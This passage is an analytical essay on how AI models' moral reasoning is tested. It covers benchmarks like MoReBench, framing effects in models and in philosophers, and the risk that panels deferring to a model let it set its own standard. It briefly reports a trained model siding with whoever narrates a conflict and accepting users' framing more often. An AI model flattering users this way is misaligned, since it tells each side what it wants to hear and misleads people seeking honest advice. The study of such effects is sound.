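Kilov and colleagues tried to separate the parts of moral skill. They asked six models and 22 members of the public to read short moral scenarios, pick out the features that mattered, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would need to know. The researchers chose the best human answer for each scenario, and 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs. No model did worse than the humans on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

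But the writer of a short scenario has already left out most of what doesn't matter. Someone who finds an injured stranger in the street has to see for themselves that the injury matters and the day of the week doesn't. So Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios with the important features buried among irrelevant details, and several of the models then did significantly worse than people at finding them. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. Even so, tests should include irrelevant details, because the mother's question would also come with a long story about her son.

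MoReBench tests moral reasoning with 1,000 dilemmas, each with a list of points that professional philosophers thought a good answer should cover. Strong models covered only about 60–75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores understate the models' ability because the philosophers had listed considerations while the models had written advice, and good advice doesn't mention everything. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write lists too, the lists captured 84–89% of the philosophers' points.

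Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. Some demanded a particular wording or bundled several points together. After they had the rule-breaking criteria rewritten in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 on the rewritten test and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the test now barely distinguishes between them. Most parents could list safety, privacy and trust as considerations for the mother, but her difficulty is deciding among them. Zhu and Lazar accept that lists of criteria can't show whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

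Other tests change something irrelevant and check whether the verdict changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept a conflict the same but varied how the narrator told it and how the model was asked for a judgment. Either change could alter the verdict, including whether the model blamed the narrator. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing an emotion reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no verdicts, with smaller shifts in more capable models.

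Training a model to be more consistent doesn't necessarily make it fairer. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model trained with rewards it gave to its own moral arguments. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous cases before the training and 6.6% afterwards. But it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5% of the time, up from 5.2%). It also still tended to side with whoever was telling the story, even when it heard the same conflict from each side, so a model like that might tell the mother that she was right to look and tell her son that she wasn't.

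### Whether moral philosophers do better

It would be unfair to hold this against AI models if human experts were just as easy to sway. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which moral philosophers read hypothetical cases affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. Many philosophers had expected training to reduce this effect, so Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a second study that gave training a better chance to help.

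*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one problem, a disease was expected to kill 800 people, and participants chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-four chance of saving everybody and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read how many people each programme would save, and others read the same outcomes described as deaths. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths, and 32% chose it when they were described as lives saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%.

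The researchers also used versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person can save five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the person has to push or drop someone in front of it. Of the professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two actions equally good or bad when they read about the diversion first, and 56% when they read about it second. The order mattered somewhat less to the other philosophers (42% and 52%), though the difference between the groups could have been chance. Asking people to consider other ways of describing the case and making them wait before answering didn't reduce the effects.

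Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing and found a small advantage for moral philosophers in one. That test used a case in which a man can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Ordinary people were more willing to have him do it if the question mentioned the five who would live than if it mentioned the fisherman who would die. The philosophers showed no significant difference. But Wiegmann later agreed that the ordinary people's result would no longer be significant after a correction for running several tests, so even this advantage is uncertain.

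An error theorist might wonder what these people were getting wrong, if there are no moral facts. When a reader raised a similar point, Horvath replied that even if intuitions only reveal what a person is committed to, a bias can stop people from finding that out. Someone who accepts the gamble under one description and rejects it under the other has not worked out what they think about risking lives. The philosophers' training may still help them in a long argument, which these experiments didn't test. But the results mean that an AI model could match human experts at judging short cases without being immune to framing.

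### Knowing the theory and living well

Philosophers also disagree about what a moral expert is. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, describe one account in which moral experts are people who think better about moral questions than most others do. Peter Singer and Deane Wells, for example, held that a moral expert must understand moral concepts and theories, argue well and have good information about the question. AI models already seem close to meeting these conditions. A more recent version also requires avoiding bias, which the evidence above suggests is hard for both models and philosophers.

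Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that a moral expert must know the correct or best moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, for instance, the expert must accept it and use it to support her advice. Otherwise, people have no good reason to trust her. Cholbi's account assumes that there are moral truths, so error theorists will conclude that it makes moral experts impossible. He gives unicorn biology as an example of a field where there is nothing for an expert to know.

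On the other main account, moral experts are people who act well, even if they may not be able to explain how. Ordinary people seem to hold a similar view. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, found that they associate moral experts with a virtuous character. Someone can have one kind of expertise without the other. According to BioEdge's *Ethicists no more moral than other professionals, says new study*, most ethicists said it was bad to ignore students' emails, but they answered only 62% of them, not significantly more than the 58% answered by non-philosophers.

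Bina and colleagues conclude that both kinds of people are moral experts, and that nobody has to be both. This seems right. The philosopher Julia Driver compares moral expertise to expertise in a language, which a fluent speaker, a grammarian or a poet may have. An AI model that only gives advice could be like the grammarian. It has no children, so its conduct can't show whether it would be a good parent. A model that acts for people, by handling their money or writing to their relatives, leaves a record of conduct to examine.

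Disagreement among philosophers makes the first kind of expertise harder to check. *Moral Realism and Expert Disagreement* (Singh, 2020) discusses Brian Leiter's argument, taken from Nietzsche, that the absence of objective moral facts best explains centuries of disagreement among moral philosophers. In a survey of 1,972 philosophers, 25.9% favoured theories based on duties, 23.6% favoured judging acts by their consequences, 18.2% favoured theories based on virtue, and 32.3% gave some other answer. If Cholbi is right that an expert must know the correct theory, at least two-thirds of these philosophers do not qualify, whichever theory is correct.

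Singh replies that philosophers disagree about most things, including whether there are objective moral facts, so Leiter's argument would also show that his own conclusion is not objectively true. This reply works against anyone who relies on disagreement alone, but Mackie also had the argument from queerness. Singh adds, following David Brink, that astronomers once disagreed about black holes, and nobody inferred that there was no fact of the matter. But astronomers had telescopes to settle the question, and moral philosophers have nothing comparable. So even if there are moral facts, a developer can't use agreement among experts to decide which philosopher's verdicts to train a model on.

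### When the judges ask the machine

Developers can instead compare a model with the public, or with a panel of people who seem wise. This is the natural check on the etiquette and taste models, because such people's verdicts make up the standard. But it works only if they reach those verdicts without the model's help. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. It warns that if the system picks up its users' moral leanings, it is likely to repeat them as advice and so reinforce them.

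Suppose that researchers score a model on 100 moral questions by whether it agrees with the majority of a large panel. At first it agrees on 80. On each of the other 20, the panel splits 60 to 40 against it. Now suppose that some members of the panel start asking the model and adopting its answer, while the rest go on judging for themselves and divide as before. If the share who adopt its answer is *a*, the share of the panel that agrees with the model on one of the 20 questions is

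0.4 × (1 − *a*) + *a* = 0.4 + 0.6*a*

| Share who adopt the model's answer | Panel's agreement on the 20 questions | Model's score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 80 |
| 10% | 46% | 80 |
| 20% | 52% | 100 |
| 50% | 70% | 100 |

The majority changes sides once more than a sixth of the panel defers to the model. The model's score then rises from 80 to 100, although its answers haven't changed and nobody has thought of a new reason. If the developers train the next version on the panel's new verdicts, that version will learn the current model's opinions as if they were the public's.

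The researchers could correct for this if they knew who had asked the model. If half the panel deferred to the model and 70% agreed with it overall, for example, the other half must have split 40 to 60, as before. But people who don't use AI may differ from those who do, and the two groups talk to each other, so after a few years there may be no group left that AI hasn't influenced. It would be safer to record people's verdicts before they see the model's.

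AI models can easily end up helping to set the standard they are judged by, as happened with MoReBench. In Zhu and Lazar's study, GPT-5.4 proposed the rewritten criteria and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and both were among the models then scored on them. Neither seems to have gained an unfair advantage, since GPT-5.4's score rose by 19.6 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 17.3, close to the average rise of 18.4. The changes may well have improved the test.

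The problem is worse under some models of morality than others. If the mother wants to keep her son safe, what happens to him doesn't depend on how many parents agree with the AI. A written code also stays the same when readers are mistaken about it, at least in clear cases. Under the etiquette model, widespread deference to the AI changes the right answer. If enough parents come to expect one another not to read their children's messages because an AI told them not to, reading them becomes bad manners, just as an influential columnist can make a mistaken rule correct. The AI would then be setting the standard it was supposed to report, without anyone having decided that it should.

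Widespread reliance on AI advice weakens the taste model most, because Hume's test of time works only if people in different places and periods don't share the same prejudices. If parents in Paris, Lagos and Seoul all ask the same few AI systems, their agreement no longer shows that a judgment has survived different prejudices. Consulting several systems helps only a little, since they tend to make similar mistakes.

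People have always taken moral opinions from priests, newspapers and parents, and nobody thinks this makes all their verdicts worthless. But those sources disagreed with one another, and learning from someone isn't the same as deferring to them. Like a critic pointing out a fine passage, an AI model might point out to the mother that her son will stop writing down anything that troubles him if he knows she reads it. If she finds this reason convincing, her changed verdict is still her own, and it is some evidence about what careful parents think.

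To test whether this has happened, one can give people new cases without the machine, as researchers did with the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero. A mother who has understood the point about trust should be able to apply it when her daughter starts keeping a diary. If she has to ask the AI again, treating her agreement as independent support for its verdict would count the AI's opinion twice.
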